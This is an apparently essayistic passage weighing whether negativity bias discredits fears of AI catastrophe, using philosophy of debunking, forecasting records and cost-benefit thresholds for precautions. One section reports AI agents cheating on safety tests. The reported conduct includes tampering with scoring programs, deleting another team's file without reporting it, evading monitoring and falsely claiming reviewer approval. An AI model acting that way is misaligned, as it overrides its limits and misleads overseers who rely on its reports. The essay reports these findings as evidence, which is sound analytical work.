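In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the source of disagreement about existential risk in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break the interviews down into conclusions and the premises behind them. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then paired pessimistic conclusions with optimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the two speakers contradicted each other.

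Most of the contradictions were about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do today and that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects that people will have AI assistants to protect them from hostile AI, much as spam filters protect them from spam, and that countermeasures will keep pace with threats as they have in the past. Yampolskiy thinks a permanently safe AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because it would need software with no faults for a hundred years or more, and a single failure could be final. By contrast, people who disagreed about AI companions differed mainly over values and what counts as a real relationship.

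The worried don't seem to mind extinction more than the optimists do, which is some evidence against the idea that they simply feel more strongly about bad outcomes. They may still be biased, because a frightened person may find gloomy forecasts more convincing and then sincerely offer them as reasons. Koçak and colleagues caution that what people argue needn't match the private reasoning behind their opinions. Examining the arguments is still useful because claims about whether countermeasures will keep pace can be checked against evidence, unlike most claims about someone's temperament.

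### Who becomes an expert

Self-selection could explain differences between groups of experts without anyone becoming more biased. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science students put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 1%. The average is about 3%. If 50 of the worried students and 18 of the others go to work on AI safety, the average among those 68 will be about 15%, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

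Something similar happened at Harvard. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was ten times the median AI researchers gave to almost the same question in 2023. The Harvard question assumed that companies would continue unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates, and AI had advanced a good deal by 2026. But much of the difference must have come from who chose to attend.

Selection can also make experts too calm. A student who believes that AI will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and a researcher may resign after coming to believe it, as Coxon did. Those who remain at the companies will then be less worried than the people who considered working there. Kestin and Soares mention this possibility when they compare their audience with AI researchers. So the high risk estimates from people who work on AI safety, and perhaps the low ones from many people who build AI,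 partly reflect who went into each field. Negativity bias may influence which field people choose, but interest, friends and salaries do too.

### What forecasters got wrong

One way to judge between worried experts and calmer forecasters is to compare how well they have predicted AI so far. Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated AI progress. Kestin and Soares mention that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted.

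In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the experts were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters, and they also seem to have predicted advances in AI better. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances that then happened, while experts had given them 24.6%. Any forecaster would look too cautious on a list of only things that happened, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than either number.

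These are errors about what AI can do, but an estimate of catastrophe depends on more than that. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI this century, and a 2% chance that it would then wipe people out. The chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If recent progress persuades the forecaster to raise the first number to 90%, the result becomes 1.8%. It cannot exceed 2% unless the second number rises, and that number depends on what such a system would want and whether people could control it. A good record of predicting what AI will be able to do is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge either.

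Faster AI progress is indirectly connected to the risk of catastrophe, because it leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. It also brings benefits sooner, and forecasters who underestimated AI will have underestimated those too. But even if fear led the worried experts to exaggerate how fast AI would advance, their forecasts of those advances were still more accurate than those of the calmer superforecasters.

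### Setting a date to reconsider

A worried person could also test their worry by deciding in advance when to review it. Valentine, a long-standing member of LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss the dangers of AI, suggested this to its readers in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). Valentine accepts that the danger is real but thinks the desperate tone of the discussion has another source, perhaps childhood pain that people project onto the world. A friend of Valentine's compared the talk of doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever but actually loops. Valentine proposed that if catastrophe still feels just around the corner in 2028, much as it did in 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

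The proposal is fair to the people it criticises, because they need not change anything until the date arrives. But 2028 may be too early. In the replies to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one reader said that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against them. Another suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, because companies will probably have had to slow the growth in computing power by about 2030.

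Valentine hadn't known this, having heard almost entirely from people who were worried about the next few years. One reader thought that short forecasts spread better than long ones. This kind of negativity bias affects which forecasts people pass on. It can make worried experts seem more alarmed to outsiders than they are, even if every expert's own estimate is sound.

Survival alone is also a poor test. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, humanity would have about a 98% chance of getting through the first two years. Someone who began by thinking that Hubinger and a sceptic who saw no danger were equally likely to be right should then lower their confidence in Hubinger from 50% to about 49.5%. "Feels basically like it does today" is a risky standard because it relies on the same feelings whose reliability is in question. A review would be more useful if both sides wrote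 down beforehand what they expected to see by the date, such as whether AI systems would still break out of test environments after companies had tried to stop them.

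## When showing a bias defeats a belief

Someone who worries about AI partly because of negativity bias could still be right to worry. How frightened or calm a person is doesn't settle whether their argument is good. People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the Oxford philosopher Kahane (2011) illustrates the fallacy with the theory that a skin disease led Karl Marx to his ideas about alienation. Marx may have had the disease, which is agonising and can cause self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to doubt Marx's ideas because of a medical diagnosis. Critics would still have to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave.

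The origin of a belief can still show that the belief is unreliable, as it did for the woman who dreamt her departure time. Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs "off-track" if it doesn't depend on what is true. One example is tossing a coin to decide what to believe. Another is the bias of a mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much.

### What the debunker has to prove

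Kahane puts debunking arguments into a standard form. For negativity bias and AI, it goes like this:

1. Negativity bias explains why a person believes that an AI catastrophe is likely (the causal premise).
2. Negativity bias is an off-track process (the epistemic premise).
3. The person is therefore not justified in believing that an AI catastrophe is likely.

A bias can play some part in a belief without satisfying the causal premise. If Einstein had had more talent for music, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, a student might start reading about AI risk because she is anxious, and then reach her conclusion because of the arguments. But if anxiety made weak arguments seem strong to her, the debunker can dismiss her reasons along with her belief, because both have the same off-track source.

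Kahane writes mainly about moral belief, where people often run out of reasons and can only say that something seems wrong. He thinks debunking matters most there, because someone who loses an intuition may have no other support for the belief. People who disagree about AI can run experiments, inspect models and check forecasts. Losing a gut feeling about AI therefore matters less, at least to someone who has looked at that evidence or relies on people who have.

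### Possible error and probable error

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. So telling a researcher that she fears AI only because of what she has read is not an objection to her fear, unless what she read was misleading.

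The harder cases are beliefs whose causes don't support them. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

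Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses White's view that someone like Cohen should be troubled because equally able people with the same evidence disagree with him. She thinks this can't be the whole explanation. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Her point matters for negativity bias because nearly everyone is supposed to have it.

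Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then email to say that half the videos contained hidden images that made people misread the data. They won't tell you which video you saw. There is now a 50% chance that you misread the data, so you should become less confident. You can't restore your confidence by arguing that pet therapy does work, so you must have seen a video without the images.

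The experimenter can also imagine that someone has secretly manipulated her, but she has no evidence of it, so she needn't change her mind. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief when they learn that an error is probable, not merely possible. Fear could have distorted anyone's view of AI, just as anyone could be a brain in a vat. A debunker has to show that fear probably did distort people's views, and by enough to matter.

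Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. A worried person therefore can't defend their fear by saying that AI is dangerous. A sceptic also can't assume that AI is safe in order to show that worried people are biased, as James Lewis roughly did.

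### Four conditions, for the public and for specialists

Together, these requirements give four conditions that negativity bias must meet to defeat someone's belief that an AI catastrophe is likely:

- **Cause:** the bias produced the belief and left little for evidence to explain.
- **Tracking:** the bias is off-track about this kind of danger, even if it is useful for others.
- **Remaining evidence:** the person has too little other evidence to support the belief. Kahane distinguishes a belief that isn't justified from one that couldn't be, and someone who already has good independent reasons can simply switch to them.
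- **Opposing bias:** no bias of similar size pushes the estimate the other way. Vavova points out that people can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them.

Kahane calls the causal premise of an evolutionary debunking argument "an extremely ambitious empirical claim". The evidence only partly supports that premise for the public. Alarming headlines raise people's ratings of the danger, but only slightly, and many people worry because they have heard that experts do. The evidence is even weaker for specialists. A bias that Hinton and LeCun share can't explain why their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, although it could have inflated both.

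Whether an inborn fear is off-track depends on the danger it concerns. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) argues that objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. He discusses three people who correctly believe that pit bulls are dangerous. The first has no evidence, the second has compelling evidence, and the third has no evidence but was born with the belief because evolution favoured ancestors who had it. Kelly thinks the third person is not right by accident and can therefore know that pit bulls are dangerous.

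A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees. The reviewer thinks reliability isn't enough to make a belief rational if the believer has no evidence of it. In the review's example, a man has inherited a perfect sense of direction without knowing it. Blindfolded at a party, he points north ten times out of ten, but he has no reason to trust himself and is in effect guessing.

An inborn fear of AI is hard to defend on either view, because none of our ancestors met a superintelligent machine. But if people are wary of powerful strangers, as Clint thinks, and powerful agents with unknown aims have often been dangerous, then wariness of a powerful AI is at least weakly connected to the truth. That connection should be stronger for a specialist alarmed by seeing a model break out of a test than for someone alarmed by watching *The Terminator*.

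Without their gut feelings, most members of the public can rely only on specialists, who disagree. AI researchers' survey answers are enough to justify taking a chance of a few percent seriously, but they don't justify the view of the 17% of Americans who told Public First that the risk was almost certain. Specialists have other grounds for their beliefs, including arguments about whether people could control a more capable system and a growing number of tests of existing systems.

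Other biases may offset negativity bias by making AI seem safer, but their effects are hard to measure. Members of the public see chatbots do harmless things every day, and people who build AI have money and pride at stake. In the experiments by Fessler and colleagues, people's odds for claims about hazards were about a third higher than for claims about benefits. If familiarity with AI lowered the odds by a quarter, it would exactly cancel an increase of that size. Nobody has measured either effect on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. People who learn that they have both biases should therefore be less sure of their estimate, but they don't know whether to raise or lower it.

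The debunking argument is therefore strongest against someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe and has little basis for that belief except a feeling. It is weak against a specialist who puts the chance at 5 or 10% and can give reasons, because the bias doesn't explain most of the belief and the reasons don't depend on the feeling.

### What is left when the alarm is noise

Kahane describes debunking arguments as "purely negative". They can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false.

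Suppose the evidence puts the chance of some danger at 2% before anyone feels alarmed. People then feel alarmed in 95% of cases where the danger is real and in 50% of cases where it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of 1.9 to 49, so the alarm raises the chance of danger to about 3.7%.

In a thousand such cases, 20 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds in 19 of them. It also sounds in 490 of the 980 safe ones. Of the 509 alarms, 19 are correct, which is again 3.7%.

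Now suppose a debunker proves that the alarm sounds at random in half of all cases, dangerous or not. It will sound in ten of the dangerous cases and 490 of the safe ones, so 2% of the alarms are real. The estimate returns to 2% rather than zero, because a broken alarm is not evidence of safety. Someone who thinks 2% is still too high needs a reason to reject the evidence behind it, or new evidence about the danger.

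Usually a debunker can show only that an alarm may be noise, as in Vavova's experiment. If the alarm has an even chance of being noise and otherwise works as first described, it sounds on average in 72.5% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.45, and the estimate is 2.9%.

The last column of the table adds a second piece of evidence, such as a test result, that is unrelated to the alarm and five times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not.

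| The alarm | Likelihood ratio | Estimate from the alarm alone | Estimate with the other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as first described | 1.9 | 3.7% | 16.2% |
| Has an even chance of being noise | 1.45 | 2.9% | 12.9% |
| Is pure noise | 1 | 2.0% | 9.3% |

Someone who discards the alarm but has the other evidence still has an estimate of 9.3%, far above the 3.7% of someone who trusts the alarm and has no other evidence.

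An oversensitive alarm is more informative when it stays silent than when it sounds. The alarm first described is silent in only one of the twenty dangerous cases but in 490 of the safe ones, so silence lowers the estimated chance of danger from 2% to 0.2%. By this reasoning, if a nervous person has studied AI and feels calm about it, that calm is better evidence than a nervous person's alarm. But the calm is informative only if AI is the kind of thing that would alarm that person. Someone who fears snakes and heights may feel nothing about software, however dangerous it is.

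Debunking can also weaken the evidence we get from many people agreeing. If ten people were alarmed for independent reasons, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, their combined ratio would be 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, which would raise a 2% estimate to 93%. If they all inherited the same alarm and reacted to the same story, the other nine would add almost nothing to the first. Kahane quotes a similar point from Derek Parfit, that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. So wide public alarm about AI is weak evidence of danger, and so is agreement among researchers if they share a bias. Researchers' agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their views in different ways.

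### Measurements that don't depend on fear

Some evidence about AI would be the same whether or not the researchers were afraid. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary jobs, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or doing something they have no permission to do.

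In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Whether a reader finds this trivial or chilling has no bearing on whether it happened.

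OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest rates support Pinker's expectation that engineers will test their systems and fix what they find, but two large companies released models that cheated in more than half of their runs, which is evidence against it.

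People still chose the scenarios and decided what counts as cheating, and a security company may gain from finding problems. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The true rates could be higher than measured. NIST, the US standards agency, used human reviewers to confirm the cheating it found in its study of agent tests, but warns that it may have missed other cases.

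Cheating on tests is far from catastrophe. An agent can delete the wrong file without having a lasting aim or the ability to resist everyone who tries to stop it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This argument has some support. InternetUA mentions August research in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But some cheating is also consistent with LeCun's expectation that countermeasures will keep pace with threats. The results are therefore only modestly more probable if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't, and they should change an estimate of the risk only modestly.

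Fear can also affect which measurements people hear about, even if it doesn't affect the measurements. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in tests of hacking skill. Constantin (2026) covered the results in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rates of cheating ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, trying to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Few people would read an article about the 408 runs in which it didn't. The institute added that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive. In August, Scientific American ran Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* under a headline saying that agents had gone "rogue" again.

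A collection of incidents has the same weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived people. The list proves that such things happen, but it can't show how often, because nobody recorded the occasions when nothing went wrong. A reader would find alarming stories whether or not AI was safe on the whole, so their existence has a likelihood ratio not much above 1.

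Researchers can avoid this problem by counting every case in a sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of sessions each. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Two percent is reassuringly low for anyone whose impression came from headlines. It also amounts to about 170 sessions of each kind in a single sample, so anyone who used the list of 44 to judge how often agents misbehave would greatly underestimate the frequency.

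### Bias on both sides

Debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, as Kahane points out. People who are optimistic about AI may own shares in an AI company, have spent years building the technology, or have a sick relative whom it might cure. Some may find extinction too unpleasant to think about. If a motive were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to reject nearly all beliefs about AI.

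*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how someone might establish that an opponent is biased. One method is to reason that an opponent who is wrong, despite having the same evidence and being no less clever, must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this because it would let anyone dismiss every critic, including critics who know far more. A better method is to show that the opponent has ignored overwhelming evidence. This works against clever members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth from space, but neither side has evidence that strong about what a superintelligent AI would do.

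People can also point to something that tends to bias anyone in their opponent's position. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances. But if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, you may have to take his opinion seriously again. Ballantyne thinks people seldom look for such offsetting factors in those who disagree with them.

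The remaining method is to compare the opponent with oneself and find the opponent more biased. Psychologists have found that people are poor judges of this, a problem they call the bias blind spot. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, where they usually can't see it, but look for it in others by watching what they do. They also overrate themselves. In one study, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average. And they tend to take disagreement as a sign of bias. American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq, for example, saw President Bush as more influenced by self-interest than students who supported it did.

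Ballantyne compares this with flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning even though it still feels normal to her. If she has calculated how much fuel is left, she can't restore her confidence by repeating the calculation. She needs an oxygen detector or some other check that the altitude doesn't affect.

Knowing about biases isn't a reliable check against them. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who are pessimistic that people, even trained psychologists, can correct their own biases. So Pinker's expertise doesn't exempt him from the biases he writes about, nor does Alexander's training as a psychiatrist exempt him. Even the standard advice to argue against one's own first opinion can backfire, because people who struggle to find opposing arguments may become more confident that they were right.

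Kelly adds that people's views about who is biased depend on their views of the subject. People who think AI is harmless will see those who warn about it as hysterical, while people who think it is dangerous will see those who dismiss the warnings as complacent. He thinks this can be rational as well as psychological, since someone who reliably gets a subject wrong is a poor guide to it. But it also means that people often accuse others of bias because they already accept the conclusion the accusation is supposed to support.

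Early mistakes can then grow, because someone who starts with a biased view tends to trust the wrong people and become less accurate. Someone who starts with an accurate view tends to choose good sources and improve. Kelly calls this the rich getting richer. He suggests that a person who really is unbiased is generally in a stronger position to resist doubt. His reviewer replies that such a person may be more reliable without being more rational. Neither answer is much help in deciding whether to believe Hinton or LeCun, because both men presumably feel unbiased.

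The charge of bias can still favour one side when there is evidence for the bias from outside the dispute, the bias affects one side much more than the other, and the person making the claim offers little except their own word. Ballantyne thinks the charge works against scientists paid by the oil industry who deny claims about climate change. In AI, it would work against an executive who owns a large stake in a company and says its next model is safe but won't publish any tests, and equally against a campaigner who raises money by predicting extinction and gives no reasons. In both cases the charge weakens once the person produces evidence that others can check.

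To bring such a charge over negativity bias, a debunker would have to show that worried specialists have more of it than calm ones. The debunker could ask both groups to estimate the chances of other harms that will either happen or not within a year, such as a major bank failure or a deadly disease outbreak, and of some good outcomes too. The answers would give an independent reason to lower the worried group's estimates for AI if that group gave the harms much higher odds than the results justified, did not do the same for the good outcomes, and the calm group was accurate about both. If the calm group gave the harms odds that were much too low, the same reasoning would support raising its AI estimates.

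## What false alarms and misses would cost

Someone can accept that fear has inflated their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, lower the estimate, and still think some precautions are worth taking. How far they can lower it before a precaution stops being worth taking depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much of the danger it would remove.

The response threshold in the smoke detector argument was for responses that remove a danger completely, but most precautions against AI would remove only part of it. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss if there is a catastrophe, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. If the probability of catastrophe without the precaution is *p*, then taking it saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. It is worthwhile when this is more than *C*, which means when

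*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

If the precaution removes the whole risk, *r* is 1 and this is the earlier threshold in different symbols.

### Testing, waiting and halting

Having outsiders test AI models is a fairly cheap precaution. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress for a regulator that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The White House has also given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

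A more demanding precaution would stop companies from immediately using each new model to build a better one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law requiring companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the difference with pressure from investors to keep up with competitors.

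Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. If an AI that nobody can stop is six generations away, six such waits would delay it by only 84 days. Häggström wants companies to stop altogether, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

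Nobody knows what these measures would cost or how much risk they would remove, so the following numbers are only illustrations. All amounts are per American.

- A death in the catastrophe counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value US agencies give a life when they assess safety rules. Future generations count for nothing.
- Outside testing costs $100 in total and removes 1% of the risk.
- The wait lasts 75 days for each of six models, or 450 days in all, and removes 10% of the risk.
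- The halt lasts ten years and removes half of the risk.
- Waiting and halting delay AI's benefits by their full length, and each year of delay costs $20,000 in lost income and health.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Threshold if it removes a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | $100 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Wait of 75 days for each of six models | $25,000 | 10% | 2.5% | 25% |
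| Ten-year halt | $200,000 | 50% | 4% | 40% |

Someone who starts from Hubinger's lower limit of 10% could divide it by up to 100 and still find testing worthwhile, by up to four for the wait, and by up to two and a half for the halt. All three precautions would therefore still be worthwhile after the small correction that Fessler and colleagues' experiments suggest. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, only testing would be worthwhile.

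The last column matters more than any plausible correction for bias. If the precautions work a tenth as well as assumed, neither the wait nor the halt is justified even at 10%. A debunker arguing against a halt might do better to question whether it would work than to question its supporters' motives.

The table's cost for the wait is probably too high, because companies could still sell the new model and do research with older ones. If the wait is already in place, the table also makes the halt look better than it is. Replacing the wait with the halt would cost another $175,000 and remove another 40% of the risk, which is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 4.4%.

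### False alarms that did harm

The harm from precautions can go far beyond their financial cost. Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic, and blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on American fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. He also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud.

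Bush's argument has the same form as Price's argument about AI. But a probability high enough to justify doing something about Iraq could still be too low to justify invading it. Weapons inspections cost very little compared with a war, so they were worthwhile at a much lower probability.

The missile gap shows that fear can lead people to build a technology faster as well as hold it back. Americans who feared falling behind built more missiles. The closest parallel in AI is the fear that a rival company or country will develop advanced AI first, which is a reason to speed up. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states may be justified, but it could do harm in the same way if the rivals turned out to be further behind than people thought.

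Fear of a technology can also kill people by depriving them of it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less energy in very cold weather, and that this caused more deaths than the nuclear accident itself. The comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because it leaves out any later accidents that the shutdown prevented. But people who call for a halt to AI should expect some of the resulting harm to be just as hard to see.

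Pinker adds that people can't worry about everything, so exotic dangers may distract them from climate change and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction, at least from AI's present harms. Pinker also fears that people who think humanity is doomed will stop trying to help it. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. However, the survey can't establish that their pessimism caused this attitude.

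Two writers argued in September 2026 that fear of superintelligence makes AI more dangerous. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, Matthew Petti of the magazine Reason claims that strict controls would leave an unaccountable monopoly in control of the technology, and that the public would then understand AI less and have fewer tools to defend against its misuse. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, complains that people who imagine an AI able to defeat any security measure lose interest in security and put all their hopes in alignment. One of his examples is an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare data portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to Medicare's public inbox.

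If Petti or Korman is right about a particular precaution, *r* is negative, and no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify it. Petti's objection is plausible against rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, but it is hard to see how publishing outside tests would leave the public knowing less. Korman's objection doesn't fit what Anthropic has done recently. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and according to The Straits Times, Amodei says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

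### What people would lose by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, has made the most detailed case that delaying superintelligent AI would be seriously harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might be able to cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

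He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds and everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average becomes about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people a longer expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

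which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This calculation treats a 3% chance of 1,400 years as slightly better than a certain 40 years, and very few people would agree. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, and in his later models each additional year is worth less than the one before. The choice between launching now and never launching is also unrealistic, because people could launch later, when the AI is safer.

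In Bostrom's model of that choice, each year of waiting brings a 2.5% chance of dying from something else. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's wait removes only one percentage point of risk, so launching at once is better. At that starting risk, waiting is worthwhile only if research cuts the risk by at least 20% a year. If research halves it each year, the best wait is about nineteen months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is a little over nine years.

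The 2.5% figure overstates the harm of short waits because it spreads deaths evenly over an average of 40 years, when most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With 0.75% in the formula, waiting is worthwhile at a starting risk of 10% as long as research cuts the risk by about 6% a year.

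Counting deaths during a delay also raises some of the thresholds in the table above. If AI would prevent every ordinary death as soon as it arrived, which is very optimistic, and each life is valued at $10 million, each year of delay would cost $75,000 per person instead of $20,000. The threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 9% for the wait and from 4% to 15% for the halt. The threshold for testing wouldn't change, because testing in this example delays nothing. A person who accepted both Hubinger's 10% and Bostrom's hopes for medicine would have reason to support the wait but not the halt.

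Bostrom favours a short pause just after developers have built a superintelligent system and before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because developers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years. He also warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, drive research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

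Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, leaving future generations for later work. This choice greatly affects the answer, because someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent billions of future lives will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk.

### What it is worth paying to avoid a miss

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones also counts only people alive today in his main calculation, but he concludes that governments should probably spend far more on reducing the risk. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies put on a life. This makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to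 a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

He then allows for the possibility that the money does little good. In his baseline case:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years' time.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best amount is still 8.3% of GDP a year. Giving some weight to future people, equal in number to those alive now, raises the baseline figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

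Jones isn't sure of these inputs, so he ran ten million simulations with different values. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year, and in about 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. By his approximate formula, spending in the baseline case stops being worthwhile when the risk falls below about a third of 1%.

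The least certain input is how effectively spending reduces risk. Jones has no data on this, and his simulations treat every value from almost useless to almost completely effective as equally likely. There may not be enough good safety researchers to put 1% of GDP to use. But his conclusion would still hold after a large correction for bias, because he starts from a risk of 1%, which is a tenth of Hubinger's lower limit.

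Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their numbers suggest. Jones assumes that companies will build the technology, and asks how much money to spend on making it safer. Bostrom asks how long to wait for it. Both calculations favour precautions that reduce the risk without delaying the benefits, such as safety research and testing.

Irreversibility is another reason to think a miss would do more harm than a false alarm. A government can cancel a 90-day wait it finds unnecessary, but nobody can undo an extinction. A delay isn't fully reversible either, since cancelling it doesn't bring back the people who died during it.

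A reversible delay is worth more if people learn something during it. In one of Bostrom's models, developers repeatedly test a finished system, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed constant, a system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with 51% for a system with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Developers could use such tests to identify a very dangerous system quickly, but could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

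### The record of regulatory false alarms

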